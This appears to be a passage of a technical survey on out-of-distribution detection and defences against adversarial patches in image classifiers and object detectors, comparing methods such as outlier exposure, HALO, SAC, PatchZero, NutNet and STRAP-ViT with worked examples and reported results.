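Wan and colleagues object to the uniform target in outlier exposure because it ignores how outliers relate to the familiar classes. A school bus belongs to none of the truck, dog and cat classifier's classes, but it resembles a truck more than a cat. Their method, AOE, softens the classifier's own prediction and uses the result as the target. It divides the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. If the bus has logits 5, 1 and 0 and T is 5, the target is 55% truck, 25% dog and 20% cat, instead of a third each. AOE learns T during training.

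They report FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, counting familiar images as positives. They also separate near-OOD images, which look similar to the training images but show new classes, from far-OOD images, which look less similar.

On CIFAR-10, AOE reduced FPR95 from 19.8% to 17.4% for near-OOD images and from 13.1% to 10.6% for far-OOD images. The largest gain was on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where FPR95 fell from 54.8% to 46.1%. Much of the improvement seems to come from softening the targets at all, since a fixed temperature of 4.5 gave 18.7% for near-OOD and 11.4% for far-OOD images on CIFAR-10.

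Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply outlier exposure to the classifier's inner features instead of its outputs. Their method, RecOE, learns two subspaces, each a small set of directions in which features vary. One should describe the features of familiar images well, and the other those of outliers. For an image with feature vector z and a subspace with orthonormal basis U, the reconstruction error is

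e(z; U) = ‖z − UUᵀz‖²

which measures the part of z that the subspace cannot represent. The score is the error in the outlier subspace minus the error in the familiar one. For example, let z be (0.8, 0.6), with the horizontal axis as the familiar subspace and the vertical axis as the outlier subspace. (The full method first centres the features.) The familiar subspace misses the vertical part, an error of 0.36, and the outlier subspace misses the horizontal part, an error of 0.64. The score is 0.28, and a positive value means that the image fits the familiar subspace better.

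RecOE reduced FPR95 from 13.8% under ordinary outlier exposure to 4.4% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, and from 61.9% to 36.3% with the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The improvement was greatest on near-OOD images, where RecOE's FPR95 was 41.2% and the best competing method's was 63.3%. On far-OOD images, Mahalanobis++, which requires no retraining, did better than RecOE, at 27.9% against 31.5%. A version of RecOE trained and tested with only the familiar subspace had an FPR95 of 38.2% on ImageNet, close to the full method's 36.3%, so the outlier subspace contributed less than the design suggests.

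### Synthetic outliers

Suitable outliers can be hard to find. Street datasets, for example, contain few scenes with a sheep or a mattress on the road, which a street camera should recognise as foreign. One solution, VOS, creates outliers as feature vectors instead of images. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) describes how VOS fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each familiar class, samples points from its low-probability outer regions, and trains the classification part of an object detector to treat them as foreign.

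VOS only affects how the object detector classifies boxes it has already drawn. Ordinary training teaches object detectors to treat unlabelled objects as background, so they may never draw a box around the sheep. Later methods generate outliers as images. SyncOOD, for example, paints foreign objects into scenes, but its classifier still works only on boxes an existing object detector proposes.

Ilyas and colleagues train the object detector to draw the boxes too. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint them into street photographs, either on empty road or in place of a familiar object. Another model, Grounding DINO, then checked each result and tightened the box around the added object. The check matters because Stable Diffusion sometimes paints the wrong object. In 1,307 cases it replaced a car with another car,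 which would have taught the detector that some cars are foreign. Restoring the originals raised average precision on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. The final training set had 10,702 images with 82,197 familiar objects and 15,604 foreign ones, with all the foreign objects in one extra class.

The object detector then had to find real obstacles in three test sets. In RoadObstacle, it found 474 of 557 foreign objects (85%) and drew 471 false boxes. VOS, retrained on the same street photographs without the painted objects, found only 16 of the foreign objects. In RoadAnomaly, which consists of pictures from the web, the detector with the extra class found 57% of the foreign objects and drew 1,222 false boxes. A detector trained only on familiar classes, and credited for any box around a foreign object, found slightly more of them but drew 6,772 false boxes. Adding the extra class lowered mean average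 precision on familiar objects from 42.2% to 40.6%.

### How much the choice of outliers matters

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) shows that a classifier trained with outliers, a method called outlier exposure, is best at detecting out-of-distribution images that resemble those outliers. The in-distribution data was CIFAR-10, and the outliers came from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of downsized photographs. Outlier exposure had an AUROC of 99.97% on other Tiny ImageNet images and 90.63% on CIFAR-100.

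Part of the 99.97% may reflect where the pictures came from more than what they show. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, warn that when familiar images and outliers come from different datasets, a model can learn low-level differences between the datasets instead of differences between the objects. The model might then accept an unfamiliar object photographed in the familiar style.

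Taking outliers from the same collection as the familiar images removes this shortcut, but it can make far-OOD images harder to detect. Wan and colleagues used 200 ImageNet classes as familiar data and the other 800 as outliers. Compared with the softmax baseline, outlier exposure raised the AUROC on near-OOD images from 83.3% to 84.5%, but lowered it on far-OOD images from 90.1% to 88.2%. LogitNorm, which trains without outliers, reached 93.3% on the far-OOD images. In a similar test by Shen and colleagues with 100 familiar classes, RecOE lowered FPR95 but had an AUROC five points below that of ordinary outlier exposure.

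Outliers collected from the internet can also include familiar objects by accident. If the truck classifier's outlier set contains trucks, training teaches it to be unsure about them. Peng and colleagues sort unlabelled images by their energy into three groups instead of two. They add low-energy images to the familiar data, use high-energy ones as outliers, and leave out the uncertain ones in between.

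The outliers don't need to show the same objects as the test images. Of the 90 kinds of object that Ilyas and colleagues painted into streets, 20 also appeared in the test sets. Removing those 20 from training lowered one object detector's average precision by at most 1.5 points. A second detector lost 3.6 points on one test set, but removing 20 kinds that appeared in no test set lowered its score by 4.1, so the loss seems to come from reduced variety rather than missing objects. The scenery sometimes mattered as much. Adding street photographs from the same country and camera setup as that test set improved two of three object detectors by 3.3 and 4.3 points, though the third got slightly worse.

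How similar images look to a person also doesn't predict which ones will be difficult. Shah expected cars to be much easier than flowers to distinguish from leaves, but the two were about equally hard for most of the methods.

### Making a foreign image look familiar

The results so far concern foreign images that nobody has altered. An attacker can change a foreign image to improve its score, in the same way as one changes a familiar image to alter its label. If S(x) is higher for images that look more familiar, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that maximises S(x + δ) while changing no pixel by more than ε. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

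δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇S(x + δ)) )

Here ∇S is the gradient of the score, α is the step size, and "clip" returns any change larger than ε to the limit.

An attacker can defeat both scores on the violin, whose logits are 1.2, 1 and 0.8, by raising the first logit to 5. Softmax confidence then rises from 40% to 97%, and the energy falls from −2.11 to −5.03, almost the same as the truck's. The attacker can also minimise S on a familiar image, so that the system rejects a real truck.

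Lyons Keenan and colleagues give the example of a car that slows down when its camera shows something unfamiliar, such as fog. An attacker with access to the camera feed could make the fog look familiar, so the car would not slow down.

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) notes that OOD detection methods have difficulty spotting images altered to fool only the classifier, not the detector. This is expected for the softmax baseline, because an attack that makes the classifier confident in a wrong class also raises the softmax score, making the image look in-distribution.

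### Training against attacks on the score

Robust training includes such attacks in the training data. *ATOM* (2020) selects outliers close to the current boundary between familiar and OOD images, perturbs some of them to look more familiar, and trains an explicit OOD class on the selected outliers. Most randomly chosen outliers are easy to recognise, so training on them leaves the boundary imprecise, and a small perturbation can push an OOD image across it.

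ATOM does not attack the familiar images during training. Another method, ALOE, attacks both sets. Its loss is the outlier exposure loss with each image replaced by its worst perturbed version:

E[ max_δ CE(f(x + δ), y) ] + λ E[ max_δ CE(f(x′ + δ), U) ]

where CE is the cross-entropy, f(x) is the classifier's output and U is the uniform distribution. HALO, the method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, has separate terms for clean and attacked images. It asks for the right answer on the clean image, and for a prediction that changes as little as possible under attack. A further term limits the loss of accuracy on clean images.

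Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared these methods with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and six sets of out-of-distribution images. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and targeted the score each method uses. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the six sets.

| Training method | No attack | Foreign images attacked | Familiar images attacked | Both attacked |
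|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 96.7 | 64.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| ALOE | 76.5 | 59.0 | 53.1 | 35.9 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 79.6 | 77.8 | 61.8 |

Outlier exposure provided no protection. Its AUROC of 1% means that the detector almost always scored an attacked foreign image as more familiar than a real familiar one. ATOM resisted only the kind of attack it had trained on. In a small two-dimensional simulation, Lyons Keenan and colleagues likewise found that training on attacked outliers did not protect familiar points, and that training on attacked familiar points did not protect outliers. HALO did best under every kind of attack, but without an attack its AUROC was about five points below that of outlier exposure.

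### Adding noise instead of retraining

Some methods try to make an existing classifier's score more robust. They rely on the observation that small changes to an image tend to alter the score more for out-of-distribution images than for in-distribution ones. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) therefore searches the neighbourhood of each image for the lowest score and uses that score. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, found that this helps mainly when the attacker is also trying to lower the score. Under the strongest attack that raised the score, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was below 20%.

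Their own method, ROSS, makes 25 noisy copies of the image and scores each one. It takes the median score S_med and measures how much the scores vary around it, σ_med. The final score is

S_ROSS = min(S₉₅, S_med) + max(0, S_med − S₉₅) · (1 + λ/σ_med)

where S₉₅ is the value that 95% of familiar images exceed. Images above this value get a bonus for stable scores. With S₉₅ = 4 and λ = 0.05, an image with a median of 5 and a variation of 0.05 scores 6, while one with the same median and a variation of 0.5 scores 5.1. Images below S₉₅ get no bonus, because some foreign images have scores that are low but very stable.

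Stoica and colleagues used the same familiar data and the same limit of 8 per pixel as Lyons Keenan and colleagues. When they altered foreign images to look familiar, the AUROC fell to 3.8% for softmax confidence and 3.2% for energy. ROSS raised it to between 51% and 59%, depending on the underlying score, which is little better than guessing and well below the 79.6% that HALO achieved by retraining. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC with ROSS remained below 45%.

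These figures may also be too favourable to ROSS, since the attacks targeted the underlying score and not ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues tried an attack aimed at ROSS and found it weaker than the standard one, but they used only five noisy copies and half the perturbation limit.

### From faint noise to patches

Lyons Keenan and colleagues and Stoica and colleagues tested faint perturbations spread over the whole image, so their results give no assurance against patches.

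The energy score might still detect an ordinary patch. The toaster sticker's makers optimised it for a high probability of "toaster", which does not require large logits, as the shed with 97.6% for "truck" showed. But an attacker who knew about the energy score could optimise the patch for that too, and would probably succeed easily, since raising the target logit improves both the probability and the score.

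ROSS could even give a patched image the bonus meant for familiar images. A universal patch already works in many different scenes, so it may well keep working under random noise. The image's score would then be both high and stable.

A hiding patch causes the same problem for object detectors as the sheep that VOS never scored. If the detector draws no box around the person wearing the patch, a method that scores boxes has nothing to evaluate. A defence has to find the patch itself, either by learning what patches look like or by detecting that one region of the image is anomalous.

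## Training a network to locate patches

An engineer who pastes a patch into a photograph knows which pixels it covers, so labelled training examples are easy to produce. A network can learn from these examples to draw a box around a patch, or to label each pixel as patch or not. Researchers developed the main designs between 2021 and 2025, and the patches each design can find depend largely on the ones it was trained on.

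### A patch class in the object detector

Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, changed only the last layer of an existing object detector, YOLOv2. It divides the image into a grid and predicts several boxes, called anchor boxes, for each cell. Each box is a list of numbers:

(x, y, w, h, P_obj, P₁, …, P_n)

The first four values give the box's centre, width and height. P_obj is the confidence that the box contains an object, and the rest are the probabilities of the n classes, making 5 + n values in total. The modified version, Ad-YOLO, adds a probability for the class "patch", making 5 + n + 1. With the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, a standard set of labelled photographs, each box goes from 25 values to 26. For a grid of 13 by 13 cells with five boxes each, the full output grows from 21,125 values to 21,970, so the extra class adds almost no running time.

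The network should now output two overlapping boxes for a man wearing a patch, a large one labeled "person" and a small one labeled "patch". The training images carry both labels.

Ji and colleagues obtained varied patches by alternately attacking and retraining YOLOv2. They first trained it on clean photographs, then optimised patches that hid people from it, pasted these into INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, and retrained the model on the result. They repeated the attack and retraining until they had four models. Patches varied greatly between models but looked alike when made against the same one. They attacked each model five times and saved ten patches from each attack, for a total of 200. They used this alternation only to build the collection, and trained Ad-YOLO itself on 160 of these fixed patches together with clean photographs.

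Patches optimised against YOLOv2 cut its AP on people from 88.13% to 33.93%, while those optimised against Ad-YOLO cut its AP only from 86.91% to 80.31%. Ad-YOLO also located the patches with an AP of 83.91%. On photographs of people it had not trained on, its AP was 78.70% with patches from the training set and 77.82% with the 40 held-out patches. The small gap is encouraging, but each attack supplied ten patches, so the held-out ones may include near copies of patches used in training.

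The patch class may explain only part of the gain. Ad-YOLO also trained on patched people correctly labeled "person", which is a form of adversarial training, and it sometimes detected a person whose patch it had missed. The retrained models without a patch class reached at most 61.65% against patches made to attack them, although they had probably trained on fewer kinds of patch.

### Marking the patch pixel by pixel

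Ad-YOLO leaves the patch in the image, where it can still disrupt the detection of other objects because each prediction depends on a large part of the scene. *Segment and Complete* (SAC), a defence by Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), leaves the object detector unchanged and adds a separate network in front of it to find the patch and black it out.

The network, called the segmenter, is a U-Net. It compresses the image to capture its context, then expands it again to output the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss that Metzen and colleagues used for whole images, summed over all pixels.

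For each of two datasets, Liu and colleagues produced 55,000 training images, each with its own 100-by-100-pixel patch optimised against the object detector Faster R-CNN. Optimising a separate patch for each image takes a lot of computation, but it prevents the segmenter from memorising one universal pattern. During training, they replaced 30% of the patched images with their clean originals so that the segmenter learned not to mark patches in clean images.

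A segmenter often finds only part of a patch. If the patch is a square of s by s pixels, SAC can fill in the rest. It compares the segmenter's mask with every possible square of that size and accepts a square if

(number of pixels on which the two masks disagree) / s² ≤ γ

The final mask is the union of all accepted squares. If the segmenter's mask differs from the true one by no more than γ, the true square is among those accepted, so the final mask covers the whole patch. SAC tries squares of several sizes and starts with γ = 0.1. If no square passes, it raises γ to 0.37, then 0.56, and so on. If none passes even at the highest value, it treats the image as having no patch.

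### One pedestrian, step by step

Suppose a 500-by-500-pixel photograph shows a man with a 100-by-100-pixel patch on his chest, and the object detector draws no box around him.

1. The segmenter gives each of the 250,000 pixels a probability, and SAC marks those above 0.5. It marks 8,000 of the patch's 10,000 pixels but misses a strip 20 pixels wide along the right edge. It also marks 200 pixels on a shop sign by mistake.
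2. SAC compares this mask with possible squares. The true square disagrees with it on 2,200 pixels, or 22% of the patch's area, so no square passes at γ = 0.1.
3. At γ = 0.37 the true square passes, but so do its neighbours. A square 20 pixels further left contains the same 8,000 marked pixels and fits equally well. The union is a block up to 134 pixels wide and 118 tall, which covers the patch and some of the shirt around it. No square around the shop sign passes, so the sign stays visible.
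4. SAC sets every pixel in the block to black.
5. The object detector receives the masked photograph and draws a "person" box based on the man's head, arms and legs.

On COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, patches of this size lowered the object detector's mean AP from 49.0% to 14.4%. SAC raised it to 45.0% and did not reduce the score on clean images. SAC very rarely missed a patch completely. A more common error was for the object detector to label the black block as a television, a traffic light or a suitcase. Liu and colleagues suggest training the object detector on images with random black blocks to prevent this. SAC cannot help when the patch covers the object, since the pixels underneath are lost.

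The detector's confidence therefore also depends on what replaces the patch. In *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness*, Kazoom, Birman and Hadar (2024) found that patches lowered the average confidence of the object detector YOLOv5 by 22.06%. SAC restored 3.45%, and filling the region from the surrounding pixels restored 5.05%. A generative image model restored 26.61%, which raised confidence above its level on the clean images. The model probably generated clearer objects than the camera had recorded, so the higher confidence does not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

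### Attacking the segmenter during training

An attacker may design a patch to fool the segmenter as well. Liu and colleagues therefore trained it further on patches optimised to increase its own loss. At each step they found the patch P that made the segmenter's mask most wrong, then updated the segmenter to minimise

λ · (loss on clean images) + (1 − λ) · (loss on images with P)

with λ = 0.3. The correct mask follows from where they placed the patch, so this training needs no labels for the objects in the image. It doesn't involve the object detector either, which makes the attacks cheaper to compute and lets the segmenter protect other object detectors. Placed in front of SSD without retraining, SAC raised mean AP from 16.9% to 39.1% under one attack.

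Training the segmenter on fresh attacks contributed most of the protection against an attacker who targets both networks. Under such an attack on COCO, mean AP was 14.4% with no defence and 18.7% with a segmenter trained only on stored patches. Training on fresh attacks raised it to 40.5%, and completing the square raised it to 44.0%.

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) likewise trains a network to label each pixel, but uses patches of random sizes and makes no assumption about their shape. Half of the training images contain patches. PatchZero enlarges the predicted mask by a few pixels, to cover any patch pixels the network missed at the edge, and fills the region with the average colour of the dataset.

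Training has two stages. The first uses patches that attack only the classifier or object detector behind the defence. Once the patch network begins to find these reliably, the second stage generates new patches at every step, using the gradients of both networks. Starting with the second stage would work poorly, because an untrained patch network's gradients are nearly random and would misdirect the attack. The mask contains only zeros and ones, so it provides no gradient for the attack. Xu and colleagues therefore replace the hard threshold that produces the mask with a smooth curve when they compute the gradients.

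Patches covering 2% of the image reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 81.62% to 14.35%, and PatchZero restored it to 75.60% when the attack targeted only the classifier. Masking the exact patch region gave 81.42%, so mistakes in locating the patch reduced accuracy by about six points. On Pascal VOC, an object detector's AP fell from 49.2% to 6.5% under attack, and PatchZero restored it to 41.5%, close to the 43.0% with perfect masks. However, the attack on the detector could change each pixel by at most 30% of the full brightness range, a limit that doesn't apply to printed patches.

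### Learning a mask from the object detector's mistakes

A network can also learn where patches are without any labels for their location. Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, trained a U-Net called MaskNet that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The system multiplies the image by this mask, so 1 keeps a pixel and 0 turns it black. Training solves

min over ξ of E[ max over p of L( f(x′ · g(x′; ξ)), y ) ]

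Here x′ is the image with patch p, g is MaskNet with weights ξ, f is the object detector, and y is the set of correct boxes. An attack first adjusts the patch to increase the detector's loss L despite the mask. Training then updates MaskNet's weights to reduce that loss. MaskNet learns to darken patches because the detector can then find the objects again.

Chiang and colleagues trained MaskNet on COCO images, each with one 80-by-80-pixel patch at a random position, and kept the object detector YOLOv3 fixed. A 30-step attack lowered YOLOv3's mean AP from 52.3% to 26.1%. With MaskNet, the mean AP under attack was 46.8%, even though the training attacks had used only ten steps. Some masks left part of the patch visible, covered too many clean pixels, or made YOLOv3 report a person who wasn't there.

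On INRIA the improvement was far larger, from 0.5% to 89.4%, but part of it may have come from YOLOv3 learning that a blacked-out square indicates a person. Chiang and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 along with MaskNet, and every person in the patched photographs wore a patch. When people wore squares of harmless random noise, AP rose above its clean level, from 87.8% to 92.2%. Chiang and colleagues suspected this kind of shortcut in ordinary adversarial training but believed that blacking out the patch prevented it. When YOLOv3 was not retrained, noise raised AP by only 1.7 points and AP under attack was 82.0%, so 82.0% is probably a better estimate of the protection.

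### Patches without the usual texture

Optimised patches tend to have strong colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and networks trained on them learn to detect these features. Xu and colleagues explicitly rely on patches looking different from the rest of the image, and one of the patches PatchZero missed had a texture similar to its background. SAC became less effective when Liu and colleagues limited how much the attack could change each pixel, because this made the patches harder to see.

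Training on less conspicuous patches can help a network handle attacks it wasn't trained on. Xu and colleagues trained a version of PatchZero on each of three attacks and tested every version on all three. The version trained on the weakest attack, whose patches differed least from natural images, kept accuracy between 77% and 81% in every test. The other two versions did well on each other's attacks, but their accuracy fell to 72% and 67% on the weakest one. Metzen and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they trained on faint noise.

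Naturalistic patches are harder to locate. *NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that SAC and PatchZero, which had not trained on such patches, scored an AP of 0% at locating them. The paper's own detector, also called NAPGuard, is a version of the object detector YOLOv5 with "patch" as its only class. It returns boxes around suspected patches in an image, and another system has to decide what to do with them. Wu and colleagues trained and tested it on a collection of 9,266 images with 25 different patches, 15 of them naturalistic.

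They assume that a patch does its harm mainly through high-frequency detail, meaning sharp differences between nearby pixels. An ordinary patch has more of this than its surroundings, whereas a naturalistic patch has a similar amount and blends in. To prepare the model for patches that blend in, they sharpen each training image, which gives the scenery more fine detail too:

G(x) = x − ∇²x

In its simplest form, ∇²x is the sum of a pixel's four neighbours minus four times the pixel itself. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 and its neighbours 90, then ∇²x is −40 and the sharpened value is 140. An evenly coloured area stays the same. The training loss is

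(1 − α) L_d + α L_a + β L_p

where L_d measures errors in locating patches in the original image and L_a does the same for the sharpened one. L_p is the mean squared difference between the model's inner features for the two versions. With α = 0.4 and β = 10, the model has to find the patch in both versions and represent them similarly. When the finished model is in use, a filter also blurs regions with strong low-frequency content, so that natural detail there distracts it less.

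A YOLOv5 trained on the same images without these changes had an average AP of 52.09% on naturalistic patches, while NAPGuard reached 91.00%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the new loss. Over all patches, the loss alone raised AP from 76.84% to 91.89%, while the blur alone raised it only to 77.19%. Limiting the model to a single class may also help. A version that also had to recognise other objects, as Ad-YOLO does, scored 30.76% on naturalistic patches.

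An attacker could try to violate the assumption about high frequencies by making the patch smooth. Chiang and colleagues added a smoothness penalty to their attack, and the resulting patches still lowered the AP of an undefended YOLOv3 on INRIA from 87.4% to 7.3%. MaskNet handled smooth and ordinary patches almost equally well, but it had been trained on both.

### Recognising parts of a patch

Instead of learning the appearance of whole patches, a network can learn smaller features that different patches may share. Kumar and Agarwal (2025), in *A Unified, Resilient, and Explainable Adversarial Patch Detector*, take this approach with AdvPatchXAI. It learns a set of prototype parts, which are recurring local patterns, without anyone labelling them. A final layer decides from these parts whether the image contains an attack. In general, a layer of this kind computes a score

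s = Σ_k w_k a_k

where a_k is how strongly prototype k appears in the image and w_k is its learned weight. Because the layer is sparse, most of the weights are zero. If a burst of saturated colour has weight 2 and strength 0.9, and a hard straight edge has weight 1.5 and strength 0.2, they contribute 1.8 and 0.3. An operator can see that the colour mattered most and where it was in the image. This gives an explanation and a rough location, but not the exact outline that SAC needs to black out a patch.

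The training also includes a decorrelation loss, which discourages the network from learning the same feature more than once. If two prototypes respond to the colour of the training patches, both miss a new patch in other colours. Prototypes that respond to different features give the network more ways to recognise the new patch. Kumar and Agarwal report that AdvPatchXAI detects patches absent from its training set, even when the images also contain unfamiliar corruptions such as noise.

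### Other shapes, sizes and scenes

SAC's guarantee applies only to squares of the sizes it tries, which on COCO range from 25 to 125 pixels. When the shape is unknown, SAC blacks out both the pixels that the segmenter marked and any squares that pass. This covers other shapes but can hide much more of the image than necessary. For example, if the segmenter perfectly marks a patch of 200 by 50 pixels, no square fits it well, so SAC keeps raising γ until squares of 125 pixels pass at about 0.85. These squares can extend above or below the patch, and together they cover about 200 by 200 pixels, four times the patch's area. Even so, SAC trained only on squares remained effective against rectangles, circles, triangles and other shapes.

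PatchZero does not have this problem because it never completes a shape. Diamond, octagonal and rectangular patches reduced an undefended object detector's mean AP from 27.33% to 0%. PatchZero, trained only on square patches, restored it to 20.67%. MaskNet is more sensitive to such changes. Its AP on INRIA fell from 88.6% to between 81.0% and 82.5% when Chiang and colleagues changed the position, size or proportions of the patches.

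Printed patches vary even more, because the camera's angle changes their shape and the light changes their colours. Liu and colleagues had annotators outline the patches in APRICOT, a set of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, then trained SAC's segmenter on 54 of the patches and tested it on the other six. SAC reduced the attack success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, but that is a fall from only 11 successful attacks to three, in 138 test photographs. The attacks were also weak even without SAC, because the patches' makers had optimised them against other object detectors.

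Patch scale seems to cause more trouble than patch shape. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), NAPGuard's AP fell from 99.46% on INRIA to between 43% and 58% on high-resolution driving images because it missed patches or drew boxes that were too small. *Segment and Recover* (Gu and Jafarnejadsani, 2025) also concludes that existing defences, designed mainly for stationary scenes, struggle when a patch changes in scale, as when a car approaches a sign. More varied training data can reduce such failures. Zheng and colleagues improved existing defences by 15.09% in AP@0.5 with a more diverse collection of patches.

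## Detecting patches without examples of patches

The networks described so far learn what patches look like, and they do best on patches that resemble their training examples. A defence can instead model ordinary image content and flag any region that departs from it. This applies the idea behind whole-image OOD scores to parts of an image. Such a defence needs no new training data for a new kind of patch, but it may also flag harmless things that are unusual, such as a brightly printed shirt.

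### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. If it can only rebuild ordinary content, it will rebuild a patch badly, and the difference between input and output will be largest where the patch is. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces NutNet, a defence built on this idea.

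A small patch hardly changes the average reconstruction error over a whole photograph, so NutNet cuts a 416 by 416 pixel image into 1,024 blocks of 13 by 13 pixels and rebuilds each one separately. Lin and colleagues chose this size because successful patches in earlier attacks were at least about a thirtieth of the image's height. Smaller blocks would catch smaller patches but raise more false alarms. Because the network only has to rebuild small blocks, it needs only about 5,000 parameters, compared with over a million in SAC's segmenter.

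Training on clean images alone fails because the autoencoder learns to copy whatever it receives, including patches. Lin and colleagues therefore paste stretched blocks of random noise onto some training images. They train the network to reproduce clean images, but to output noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 when an image contains pasted noise. This "destructive training" resembles outlier exposure with noise as the outliers. Without seeing any adversarial patches, the network loses its ability to rebuild unfamiliar patterns.

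NutNet then combines two masks, so that it turns a pixel grey only if both the pixel's error and the average error of its block are above their limits. Suppose the limits are 40 for a pixel and 20 for a block, on a scale of 0 to 255. A block on the patch has an average error of 60, so NutNet turns every pixel in it with an error above 40 grey. A block of leaves has a few pixels with an error of 50 but an average of only 8, so NutNet leaves it unchanged.

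Lin and colleagues found that, across their tests, NutNet raised average precision (AP) under hiding attacks from 49.3% to 72.6%. Under appearing attacks, where a lower AP is better because the detected object does not exist, it cut AP from 80.1% to 2.0%. Much of the remaining loss under hiding attacks came from the patch physically covering the person. With the largest patches, AP was 34.4% with NutNet, close to the 33.4% measured when a plain grey square replaced the patch.

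NutNet covered 97% of the patch area on average in a test with rotated, shrunken and otherwise altered patches, against 53% for SAC. This measure does not penalise a defence for covering more than the patch. Zheng and colleagues used one that does, which helps to explain why they rated NutNet as only average at locating patches. They also found that it tends to mistake background for a patch. On clean images, NutNet lowered average AP from 92.7% to 89.4%, a larger drop than the 0.4% that Lin and colleagues reported. SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, which had all been trained on patches, barely lowered it.

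### Outlying fragments

A defence can also compare each part of an image with the rest of it, so it needs no separate set of clean images. ODDR, presented at the vision conference ICCV in 2025, cuts the image into fragments, flags those whose features are statistical outliers, and removes some of their detail. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to small processors such as those in robots and surveillance cameras.

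PatchBlock slides a window of 50 pixels across the image and measures how closely the contents of each window relate to those of its neighbours. The measure is mutual information,

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where p(x, y) is how often value x in the window occurs together with value y next to it. It is zero if the two are unrelated. Windows that overlap a patch had unusually high values.

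An isolation forest then picks out the unusual windows. It repeatedly cuts the range of values in two, and an outlier ends up alone after fewer cuts than a typical value. If one window scores 0.9 and the rest score between 0.2 and 0.4, a random first cut between 0.2 and 0.9 isolates that window 71% of the time. PatchBlock speeds this up by choosing cuts that separate the values clearly. Finally, to remove the fine structure that the attack depends on, it breaks each flagged window into simple patterns and keeps only the strongest, which retain 85% to 90% of the information.

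PatchBlock raised ResNet-50's accuracy against Brown and colleagues' toaster patch from 3.0% to 68.7%, compared with 79.5% on clean images. It raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 0% to 77.9%, close to the 83.9% on clean images. On the smallest device, PatchBlock took about 0.32 seconds per image, roughly three to four times as long as the classifiers. It was still faster than ODDR, which took 0.43 seconds, and Jedi, discussed below, which took 1.13 seconds.

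The results for object detection are weaker evidence. On INRIA, the score rose from 14.28% to 92.86%, but these percentages match 2 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have included very few images. PatchBlock also flags a fixed share of windows in every image, whether or not it contains a patch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the performance loss on clean images as minimal, but their tables do not include it.

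### High entropy

Jedi looks for regions with high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels with value i. The entropy is 0 for a plain grey wall, 0.69 for a region that is half black and half white, and 5.55 for one that uses all 256 brightness levels equally. Many patches have high entropy because their colours vary widely. Jedi maps entropy across the image, marks the regions above a threshold, completes the marked shapes with an autoencoder and replaces the pixels inside them based on their surroundings. *Saliuitl*, by Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, says that the threshold depends partly on statistics from known patches, so Jedi still relies on some examples.

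Foliage, gravel and crowds also have high entropy, while a smooth or blurred patch may not. Lin and colleagues found that Jedi lowered YOLOv2's mean AP on clean COCO photographs from 38.0% to 21.1%. On INRIA, a naturalistic patch left YOLOv4 with an AP of 87.7%, and adding Jedi reduced this to 72.8%, a larger drop than the patch itself had caused.

### Divergence from a clean reference

STRAP-ViT asks how far a region differs from what is normal at that position, which entropy alone cannot measure. It works inside a vision transformer, which divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 squares and converts each one into a list of numbers called a token. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, score each token z as follows:

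1. Convert the token into probabilities, p = softmax(z/T), where T is a fixed temperature.
2. Take the reference q, which is the average of p at the same position over a set of clean images.
3. Compute the midpoint M = (p + q)/2.
4. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD = H(M) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H is the entropy defined above.
5. Use its square root, s = √JSD, as the anomaly score.

The divergence is 0 if p and q are identical and at most log 2 ≈ 0.69, so s lies between 0 and 0.83. A real token has hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Let the reference be q = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), with an entropy of 0.639.

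| Token | p | H(p) | H(M) | JSD | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.802 | 0.731 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| Patched, higher entropy | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 1.055 | 1.040 | 0.193 | 0.44 |
| Patched, same entropy as q | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.639 | 0.949 | 0.310 | 0.56 |

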